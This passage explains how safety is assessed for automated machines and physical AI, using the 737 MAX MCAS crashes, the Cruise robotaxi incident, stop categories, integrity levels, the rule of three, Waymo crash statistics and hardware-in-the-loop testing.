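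The pilots could override MCAS with switches that trim the nose up. MCAS then waited five seconds and, if the sensor still showed a steep angle, pushed the nose down again. This resembles a web retry, and it depended on a similar assumption, that every new activation would start from the same position. Boeing expected pilots to return the aircraft to neutral trim each time.

For a while the crew came close to doing so. After they retracted the flaps for the second time, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes, and they trimmed the nose up after each activation. Then the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. Over the next four activations, in less than 50 seconds, the trim setting fell from 5.4 to 3.4, 2.9, 1.3 and 0.3, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. The first officer pulled on the control column with up to 46 kg of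 force, but the aircraft still descended. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

The aircraft's recorder stored both sensor readings, so the data needed to detect the fault were on board. Boeing's design included a warning for when the sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Only about 20% of airlines bought that display, and Lion Air had not. Boeing had found the error in 2017 and judged that it did not affect safety.

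KNKT traces MCAS's reliance on a single sensor to Boeing's hazard assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "Major", a step below "Hazardous", so the rules did not require it to analyse the effects of each part failing. The assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Simulator tests for the assessment never included MCAS moving the stabiliser by the full 2.5° it could command, and Boeing did not evaluate repeated activations together with all the other alarms. KNKT's nine contributing factors also include maintenance, crew coordination and the lack of any mention of MCAS in the flight manuals.

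On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault. They used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, trimmed the aircraft with a hand wheel and reached Jakarta. Boeing had considered that crews could use these switches but would not need them, which KNKT calls incorrect.

In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed after a sensor fault, this time in Ethiopia. The crash killed all 157 people on board, according to Key.Aero, an aviation news site. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and objected that the Ethiopian final report left out its evidence for this. A calibration error and a bird strike are very different faults, but both gave the software a wrong angle.

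The approved fix compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by at least 5.5° for a set time, the system that contains MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight, according to Aviation Today (2020). MCAS can also act only once per steep-angle event, and never so strongly that the pilots cannot counter it with the control column alone. Like the calculation above, the comparison uses a threshold and a waiting time. A false alarm does little harm here because the aircraft can fly without the function, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*.

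### Safe states and stop categories

A safe state is a condition in which a machine poses an acceptably low risk after a fault. A fail-safe design moves the machine to such a state when something breaks. Many robot joints, for example, have brakes that a spring closes and electricity holds open, so a power cut locks the joints. A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, at least until the machine can reach a safe state. MCAS can switch off in flight, but the airliner as a whole must be fail-operational because its nearest safe state is on a runway, which may be hours away.

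For machines that can stop, IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the actuators immediately.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then removes it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, but without power the motors cannot help slow the machine, so a fast arm may take longer to stop than it would under category 1. Whether the arm drops its load depends on the gripper. A suction gripper that loses its vacuum drops the 20 kg box even if the brakes hold the arm still. Category 2 keeps the grip but relies on the motors and software that may have caused the problem.

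A humanoid robot is harder to stop safely because it needs power to stand. If a 1.6-metre robot loses power while leaning 5° and topples like a rigid rod, it hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at roughly 25 km/h. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which would change the speed and direction of the fall. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and both end with the power off.

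Under category 1, a humanoid could first lower itself to a stable position. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new Agility Robotics model that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall if it loses power. But kneeling takes time and working legs, so a robot can use it when a person comes too close but may be unable to when a knee motor has failed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods that tolerate hardware failures and falls as a recent research trend, and finds that safety standards lag behind the technology.

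The safe response can also change during a single task. Gill-Lakhowal points out in *Physical AI Safety* (2026) that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. If a robot arm stops just before lifting a 20 kg box, the box stays on the shelf, but stopping a second later leaves it hanging over an aisle. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that companies approve a way to exit each action in advance and test it by withdrawing the robot's permission at random moments.

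### The robotaxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco stopped after a crash and then made a pedestrian's injuries worse. The taxi was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

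A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane. She entered it about 6.6 metres ahead of the robotaxi and 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, but the robotaxi sent its brake command about half a second later and struck her at 30 km/h. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact with her underneath, and 0.05 seconds later it started to pull over to the side of the road.

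The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Her body resisted the movement, and a front wheel began to spin. Two seconds later, the software registered the wheel slip as a fault and slowed the car to its final stop, without identifying a person as the cause. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

The car was following its design. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software either pulled the car over or kept it in place after a collision, depending on factors such as where the impact had occurred. It classified this collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part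 of it had hit her and got its own position wrong.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the usual sense. Safety engineers call this kind of problem a functional insufficiency: every part works as specified, but the specified behaviour is inadequate for the situation. A watchdog or a check for broken sensors would not have detected it.

Carmakers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the option with the lowest risk. There was a reason to pull over, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance, and Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked streets. But the car did not need to decide in a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, while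 it was already moving, and the video showed them a person thrown onto the bonnet. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for such help, and should not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath.

That rule seems right for a collision with a person, though it would leave more cars standing in traffic after false alarms. Cruise adopted a narrower version. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, so the case against the design may be stronger than it appears from them.

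### Humanoid incidents in 2026

Much less is known about the humanoid accidents that circulated as videos in 2026. In June, a robot giving a martial-arts demonstration in China kicked a child. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) calls the kick accidental and says the incident ended well. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If the engineers are right, this was closer to the Cruise crash than to Lion Air, because no part had failed and the danger came from a planned movement with a child in reach. Neither article establishes why the child was so close or whether the robot could detect people.

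In August, a humanoid practising for a sprint in Beijing ran past the finish line at full speed, hit a padded wall, stumbled backwards and fell, and sparks burst from its hip. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, could not independently confirm that video of the crash was authentic, although footage from several angles suggests it was. A second robot, made by the Chinese company Unitree, also failed to slow down in time on a training run and hit an electrical box. The cause is unknown in both cases, and a late stop command, slipping feet and motors at their torque limit could all look the same on video.

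## How much testing would show that a machine is safe?

A video of a humanoid running into a wall shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often to expect it. Safety engineers first decide how rare a failure has to be and then look for evidence that it is that rare. For failures that can kill, getting that evidence may take more testing than anyone can do before release.

### From severity to a failure rate

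Carmakers who follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for deaths. Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and E4 means more than 10% of driving time. Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how well people could still prevent the harm. C1 means at least 99% of drivers could prevent it, and C3 means fewer than 90% could. The sum of the three numbers gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest level. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

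Suppose a faulty motor pulls a car's steering gently to one side on the motorway. A crash there could kill (S3), and the car spends a lot of time on motorways (E4). If almost every driver could hold the wheel straight, the fault is rated C1 and the three numbers add up to 8, which is ASIL B. In a driverless car nobody holds the wheel, so the same fault is rated C3 and the level rises to ASIL D. Boeing made a similar judgement about pilots when it rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "Major". Aviation rules allow a "Major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "Catastrophic" one only once in a billion.

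IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The table compares these ranges with less strict targets. Its first three rows assume a machine that runs around the clock and performs 10,000 actions a day, like the robot from Rachman and colleagues that makes 100 mistakes a day at 99% reliability.

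| Target | Failures allowed | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| LLM evaluation score of 90% | 1 in 10 actions | 86 seconds |
| Robot that is 99% reliable | 1 in 100 actions | 14 minutes |
| Web availability of 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 actions | 1 day |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
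| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The comparison makes the web target look slightly worse than it is, because the SIL rows count only dangerous failures while the rows above them count all failures. But if only one failure in 1,000 is dangerous, a robot that meets the web target still has a dangerous failure every 1,000 days, which is too often even for SIL 1.

The hourly rates apply to random hardware failures, which engineers can estimate from records of similar parts. For software, an integrity level sets how carefully developers must specify, review and test it. A SIL 3 label on a program therefore describes how it was developed, and its failure rate may never have been measured.

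### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each movement, and each movement is independent of the others. The chance that n movements all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all succeed, large values of p become implausible. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

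p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If a robot lifts 100 boxes without dropping one, they can rule out a drop rate above about 3% at that confidence level. An LLM assistant that passes all 50 tasks in its evaluation set may still fail on up to about 6% of similar tasks.

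To show 99.99% reliability, a team needs 30,000 trials without a failure. Google's example site gets 2.5 million requests a day and would reach that number in 17 minutes, while the robot would need three days. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test has to run almost 60% longer to support the same claim.

The rule also applies to failures per hour. If a machine fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T. To show at most one failure in a billion hours, engineers need three billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine 342,000 years, or 10,000 machines running nonstop 34 years. Even showing that a machine meets the upper limit of SIL 3 would take 100 machines 34 years.

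These figures apply only if the trials resemble the machine's actual work. A hundred lifts of the same box on the same afternoon provide little evidence of how the machine will handle wet boxes or a dark aisle. The trials have to cover the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions the machine is meant to work in, such as places, speeds and weather. They must also test the version the company will release, since a software change weakens the evidence from earlier runs.

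### Can anything replace the missing hours?

Two papers from 1993 considered whether software developers could avoid this much testing. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that they could not. Developers can fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the growing gaps between failures, but the last bugs appear so rarely that reaching the required failure rates still takes far too long.

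Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that confirming independence at such low rates would take about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict.

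Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ and gives every value equal weight. After T hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ follows the density Te^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over this belief gives

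P(no failure in the next t hours) = T/(T + t)

For t = T this is one half, so a machine that has run for a year without failing has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of getting through the next year. Someone who expects a billion safe hours after a 10,000-hour test must therefore have been almost as confident in the machine before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible grounds for such confidence, including careful development, experience with similar systems and mathematical proof. They concluded that even together these did not justify such extreme numbers.

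Airliners with software flight controls have nevertheless flown for decades with few accidents caused by software. That record is good evidence about those aircraft now, but it did not exist when regulators approved them. The 1993 argument limits what developers can claim from tests before release, but a system may be safe even if those tests cannot demonstrate it.

Engineers can make the testing feasible by testing the learned policy and a separate safeguard individually. Suppose the warehouse arm's policy makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 days, and a separate sensor fails to stop the arm once in every 1,000 dangerous movements. Multiplying the two rates gives one unstopped dangerous movement in a million days, or about 2,700 years. Showing the sensor's rate takes 3,000 successful stops, and showing the policy's rate takes 3,000 days of work without a dangerous movement, which 100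 arms can complete in a month. The multiplication again assumes that the two failures are independent, which would be false if dust blocked both the camera and the sensor.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving would show that driverless cars are safe. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving before putting them on sale.

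Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has nearly reached the smaller figure, with paying passengers on board. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 51 million of them in the last three months. Even at that pace, it would take about 42 more years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

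| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Treating the benchmark as exact makes little difference here because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, and Waymo calculated that the intervals hardly change once the benchmark covers more than 100 million miles.

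The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, but this difference is too small to rule out chance.

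The figures do not include a separate result for deaths. Waymo said alongside its data to March 2026 that it had too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles at Kalra and Paddock's rate, and even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million that the rule of three requires.

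*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, used the same method on the first 56.7 million miles. Injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries were all significantly rarer than in the human benchmark. Intersection crashes with injuries were 96% rarer, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

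### Better than which driver?

Human crash rates are harder to measure because drivers often leave minor crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies must report theirs to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

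The unit also matters. A US crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so there are about 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to compare its rate with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 would make average drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

For years nearly all such analyses came from Waymo's own researchers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a journalist who said outside work would be more credible but nobody had done it, although the data were public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, has since done its own analysis. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers removed duplicates and non-crashes from the reports companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, then judged which of the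 remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The comparison is biased against Waymo in one respect, because its cars carry expensive sensors and a light bump can push the damage over the reporting threshold.

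The study makes it much less likely that Waymo's choice of method produced the result, but it still depends on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. Other operators don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, but this cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

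People also dispute whether the average driver is the right standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In its research, Waymo also uses a stricter model, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains that Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, wants a still higher standard, a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation. By that standard, the question about a Waymo crash during a school drop-off in Santa Monica is whether the car should have been going more slowly among the double-parked cars, however fast it reacted.

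Nobody records the miles driven by careful drivers alone, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly. To beat Waymo, they would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average, which seems unlikely. Data on drivers of newer cars provide a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an insurance study of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models with driver assistance. This does not settle Koopman's objection, because a system with a low crash rate can still show poor judgement in a particular kind of situation.

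Waymo's comparison leaves some differences uncorrected. It covers surface streets in cities with little snow and makes no adjustment for the time of day. Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. This probably explains little of the drop in injuries, since airbag deployments, which happen with or without passengers, fell by about as much. The figures also pool every software version since the service began, including those that Waymo changed through recalls, so they describe the fleet's history better than the latest release.

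Hardware failures also affect safety. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious crashes, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. A simulation of the driving software would not have included that crash.

Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough by using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It uses these crash statistics only afterwards, as a check.

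### Fifty attempts with a robot arm

Researchers who test robot arms usually work with dozens of trials. Suppose an arm packs a box correctly in 45 of 50 attempts. Its measured success rate is 90%, but the true rate p could plausibly be any value that satisfies

|0.9 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/50)

The square root is the typical random error in the success rate measured over 50 attempts when the true rate is p, and 95% of results lie within 1.96 such errors of p. Solving for p gives an interval from about 79% to 96%. A second arm that succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts has an interval from 67% to 89%, so the first arm may be no better. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, researchers need about 200 attempts with each arm.

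*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports a comparison that a Toyota Research Institute team designed with these limits in mind. The team trained large behavior models, which are robot policies trained on many tasks at once, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They then fine-tuned each model for a single task and compared it with a policy trained only on that task. They ran 1,800 trials on physical two-armed robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition.

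The people running the trials did not know which policy was in control. They tested all the policies from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving on to the next, so a change in the light could not favour any of them. They restored the arrangement each time by matching the live camera image to a picture laid over it. The team made the tasks hard to aim for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see.

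Overall, the results favoured the fine-tuned large models, which needed a third to a fifth of the task data to match the others. Results on single tasks were less clear, even with 50 trials each. On five long tasks that were new to the models, such as coring and slicing an apple, success rates separated the two kinds of policy in only two cases. A score that gave credit for each completed step separated them in four. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials. The team's own uncertainty intervals do not account for variation between training runs, although training the same model again could produce a better or worse policy.

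Other staff rechecked about 27% of the recorded trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them. That error rate hardly matters for policies that succeed half the time, but for a robot that is supposed to be 99% reliable, there would be more scoring errors than robot failures.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spreads testing across seven universities that own the same type of robot. Evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and record which did better. *RoboArena* then combines these judgements into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine games between different players. The ranking from more than 600 comparisons of seven policies was more accurate than one from conventional tests at a single site. Each of the 21 possible pairs was compared only about 29 times on average, but every result also helps to rank the other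 policies.

Because the kitchens, tables and objects vary widely, the ranking is more likely to hold elsewhere than one based on 50 careful trials at one station. But a ranking does not give a failure rate, and the best of seven policies may still drop one box in five. The Toyota trials would also be too few for a strict safety target. Even if a single policy had succeeded in all 1,800, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above one in 600.

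Robots at work could supply far more data. A thousand warehouse arms that each make 10,000 movements a day produce 30,000 movements in less than five minutes and three billion in 300 days. If none of those movements injured anyone, the company could claim a rate of at most one injury per billion movements, provided that it recorded every injury and left the policy unchanged. But the people working beside the arms would be exposed to the risk for all 300 days before the company had evidence that it was acceptable.

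## What do simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests and physical trials each show?

Developers can find many faults before anyone has to work beside the machine. They start with a simulated controller and a simulated plant, then replace the simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. With each replacement, faults can appear that could not occur in the earlier tests, but testing also becomes slower, more expensive and more dangerous.

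### Six stages of testing

| Stage | Real | Simulated | Can expose | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing yet; the controller is a set of equations | Controller and plant | Unstable gains | Programming errors |
| Software-in-the-loop | The control program | Its electronics and the plant | Logic errors, old or repeated messages | Timing on the machine's own chip |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The program and the type of chip it will run on | Other electronics and the plant | Rounding errors, lack of memory | Wiring and signal faults |
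| Hardware-in-the-loop | The complete control electronics | The plant and often the sensors | Missed deadlines, broken wires | Friction, wear, glare |
| Bounded physical trials | The whole machine | People and fragile goods, by stand-ins | Slipping, overheating, long stopping distances | Rare or unplanned situations |
| Supervised operation | The machine, the workplace and the work | Nothing | Unexpected objects and behaviour | Very rare failures |

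In software-in-the-loop testing, the control program runs on an ordinary computer. Processor-in-the-loop testing runs it on the kind of chip the machine will use, which may treat the same code differently. In the C programming language, a standard whole number usually takes up 32 bits on a laptop but only 16 on some small control chips, where it cannot exceed 32,767. A counter that adds one every millisecond overflows after 33 seconds on such a chip, but only after more than three weeks on the laptop. Emulating the chip in software can catch some of these errors earlier.

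All six stages are closed-loop tests, in which the system's outputs change the inputs it receives next. Replaying a recorded log is an open-loop test, without this feedback. *Physical AI* notes that replay cannot show how a task would have ended under a changed policy.

### A rig for a braking controller

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing connects the real control electronics to a real-time simulation of the physical system they control. For example, a car's antilock brake controller reads the speed of each wheel and lowers the brake pressure on any wheel that is about to lock, because a sliding tyre usually grips less and cannot steer. On the test rig, the controller receives the same power and signals as it would in a car.

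A simulator calculates the car's motion in steps of, say, one millisecond. It uses the valve positions to work out the brake pressures, the grip of each tyre and the new wheel speeds. It has to finish every step on time because the controller's clock keeps running. Interface cards then turn the wheel speeds into electrical signals. A typical sensor sends one pulse for each tooth on a ring that turns with the wheel. If the ring has 48 teeth and the wheel covers 2 metres per turn, a speed of 20 metres per second produces 480 pulses a second.

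The controller sends real currents through its valve coils and checks that the coils are present, so the rig needs either the coils or electrical loads that behave like them. Without either, the controller would report a fault and switch off before the test began.

Engineers can deliberately create faults, which is called fault injection, using switches in the wires. The switches can cut a wire, connect it to the battery or make it connect intermittently, as a loose plug would. Software can also delay, repeat or corrupt messages on the car's data network. A recorder timestamps the switches, messages and valve currents with a single clock. If it used two clocks that could differ by up to 20 milliseconds, a measured reaction time of 50 milliseconds could be anything from 30 to 70.

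### Cutting a wheel-speed signal

In an invented test, the simulated car brakes from 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) on a dry road. It slows by 8 metres per second every second and must stop within 52 metres. After one second of braking, the rig cuts the wire from the front left wheel sensor. The sensor's pulses end, as they would if the wheel had locked. Unless the controller can distinguish a cut wire from a locked wheel, it releases the brake on a wheel that is turning normally.

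If that wheel supplied 35% of the braking force, the deceleration drops from 8 to 5.2. No wheel can go from 20 metres per second to zero within a few milliseconds, so a well-designed controller marks the sensor as faulty. It then brakes the wheel again, slightly more gently than before, using the other three sensors as a guide. This brings the deceleration back to 7.5.

The engineers measure how long the controller takes to report the fault, what current it then sends to the valve, and how far the simulated car travels. If the controller takes 0.05 seconds to detect the fault and send the new command, the car covers 23.8 metres before the fault, 1.0 metre while the wheel is unbraked and 25.4 metres afterwards.

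| Time until the controller responds | Simulated stopping distance | Within 52 m? |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 48.2 m | Yes |
| 0.05 seconds | 50.2 m | Yes |
| 0.5 seconds | 52.7 m | No |
| Never | 61.4 m | No |

The car meets the limit only if the controller responds within 0.37 seconds. Engineers would probably require a faster response, such as 0.1 seconds, to leave a margin for worn tyres. They would also check that the car stays in its lane, because braking without the front left wheel pulls it to the right.

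Detection is harder at low speed. At 5 km/h the pulses arrive only every 30 milliseconds, so a rule that treats 10 milliseconds without a pulse as a cut wire would raise constant false alarms. The test therefore has to cover many speeds. Four sensors, five kinds of fault, 20 moments during the stop and three road surfaces make 1,200 combinations, which the rig runs in ten hours at 30 seconds each.

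The response time and valve current are measurements of the real controller, but the stopping distance is a calculation that depends on the simulated tyre grip and the assumption that one wheel provides 35% of the braking. Engineers need to repeat some of the tests with a real car on a closed track before relying on the 1,200 results.

### Cameras, heat and a crowded processor

A braking controller receives four trains of pulses, but a robot's model needs camera images that change with every movement. Testers can place the real camera in front of a screen, which includes the lens and image sensor in the test, but a screen cannot match the brightness of direct sunlight. They can also send computer-generated images to the robot's computer in place of the camera's signal.

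*aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone-testing system from Canada's National Research Council. A workstation simulates the flight and streams generated camera images to a Jetson Orin, the small Nvidia computer that the drone would carry. The Jetson detects objects in the images, computes the next movement and sends it back to the simulator. In a second arrangement, the drones' computers exchange messages over the real radios, so the test also includes interference and lost connections.

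They argue that HIL testing of the flight controller itself has become less important, because its exact program can now run against the simulator on an ordinary computer. The onboard computer that runs the neural networks is now more likely to cause unexpected problems. It has less memory and cooling than the developer's workstation, and a different type of processor. The tests need to show that the networks fit in its memory and still produce their outputs in time when the chip is hot.

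Chips slow down when they get too hot. Suppose a drone's camera takes 50 images a second and the network needs 18 milliseconds to process each one, just under the 20 available. If the chip slows by a fifth, each image takes 22.5 milliseconds and unprocessed images queue up. Unless the software discards old images, after a minute the drone is responding to one almost seven seconds old. A ten-second test on a cool desk would not reveal this, so the computer has to be tested in its closed casing until its temperature stops rising.

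The Canadian system's default settings would make such a test too easy. Its simulated camera produces 8 images a second at 320 by 240 pixels, while the real camera that Panerati and colleagues describe produces 60 a second at 1280 by 720, or 90 times as many pixels per second. They chose the small images so that software-in-the-loop tests could run up to about 20 times faster than real time, and developers can change the setting. They report measurements of this simulation speed but not of heat or delay, and they leave outdoor flights to future work.

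Programs also compete for the processor. *Physical AI* gives a time budget for one cycle of a control loop:

C + B + J < T

A loop will always meet its deadline if its longest computation time, its longest wait for other programs and the largest variation in its start time add up to less than that deadline. If a loop with a deadline of 1 millisecond needs 0.5 milliseconds for computation and starts up to 0.1 milliseconds late, other programs must delay it by less than 0.4 milliseconds. A test can't prove that its slowest cycle is the slowest possible, but engineers can make the test harder by running the model, the network connection and the data logging at the same time. Logging at a high rate takes up processor time, so it can change the timing it is meant to record.

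The monograph also recommends testing the robot by shutting down the program that supervises its task, freezing that program while its "still alive" signal continues, and disconnecting the network. The arm must go into its planned fallback each time. When the connection returns, the arm must reject commands that have been waiting in the queue, because the world has changed since they were sent.

### What only the machine can show

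According to *Physical AI*, HIL testing leaves gripper friction, camera exposure and the stopping response of the complete machine to physical trials. All three matter when the warehouse arm carries its 20 kg box. If damp cardboard lowers the friction coefficient from 0.4 to 0.3, a grip of 245 newtons per pad, which was barely enough to hold the box, can hold only 15 kg. Generated images that bypass the camera do not show how its exposure responds when someone opens a loading door and lets in sunlight. If the empty arm behaves like a moving mass of 30 kg and stops in 12 cm, it needs 20 cm to stop with the box under the same braking force.

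In bounded physical trials, engineers limit what can go wrong. They might start at low speed behind a fence, with a sandbag in place of fragile goods and a dummy in place of a worker. They can then make the grip fail on purpose and check that the loaded arm stops where it should.

Short trials can still miss faults that develop over a working day. In an example from the monograph, a robot that opens vials starts to drop caps once its fingers have warmed up. Small failure rates also add up over a long job. If each of 50 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If the robot detects 90% of its failures and recovers from 80% of those, each step succeeds 99.4% of the time and the whole job about 76%. These calculations assume that the steps succeed or fail independently, which they would not with worn pads or a badly calibrated camera. The trials therefore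 have to include complete jobs with warm motors, and the team should record every time a person rescues the robot.

Supervised operation shows how the arm behaves in a real workplace, but it makes some failures harder to interpret. When a supervisor stops the arm, nobody learns whether it would have stopped by itself. Engineers can recreate the situation in a simulator to find out, if the simulator is accurate enough.

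### Where simulation and reality part

A simulator can get an object's weight wrong, produce cleaner images than a real camera, or leave out delay. Panerati and colleagues add that performance suffers where separately developed programs and devices connect, and that developers often underestimate this problem.

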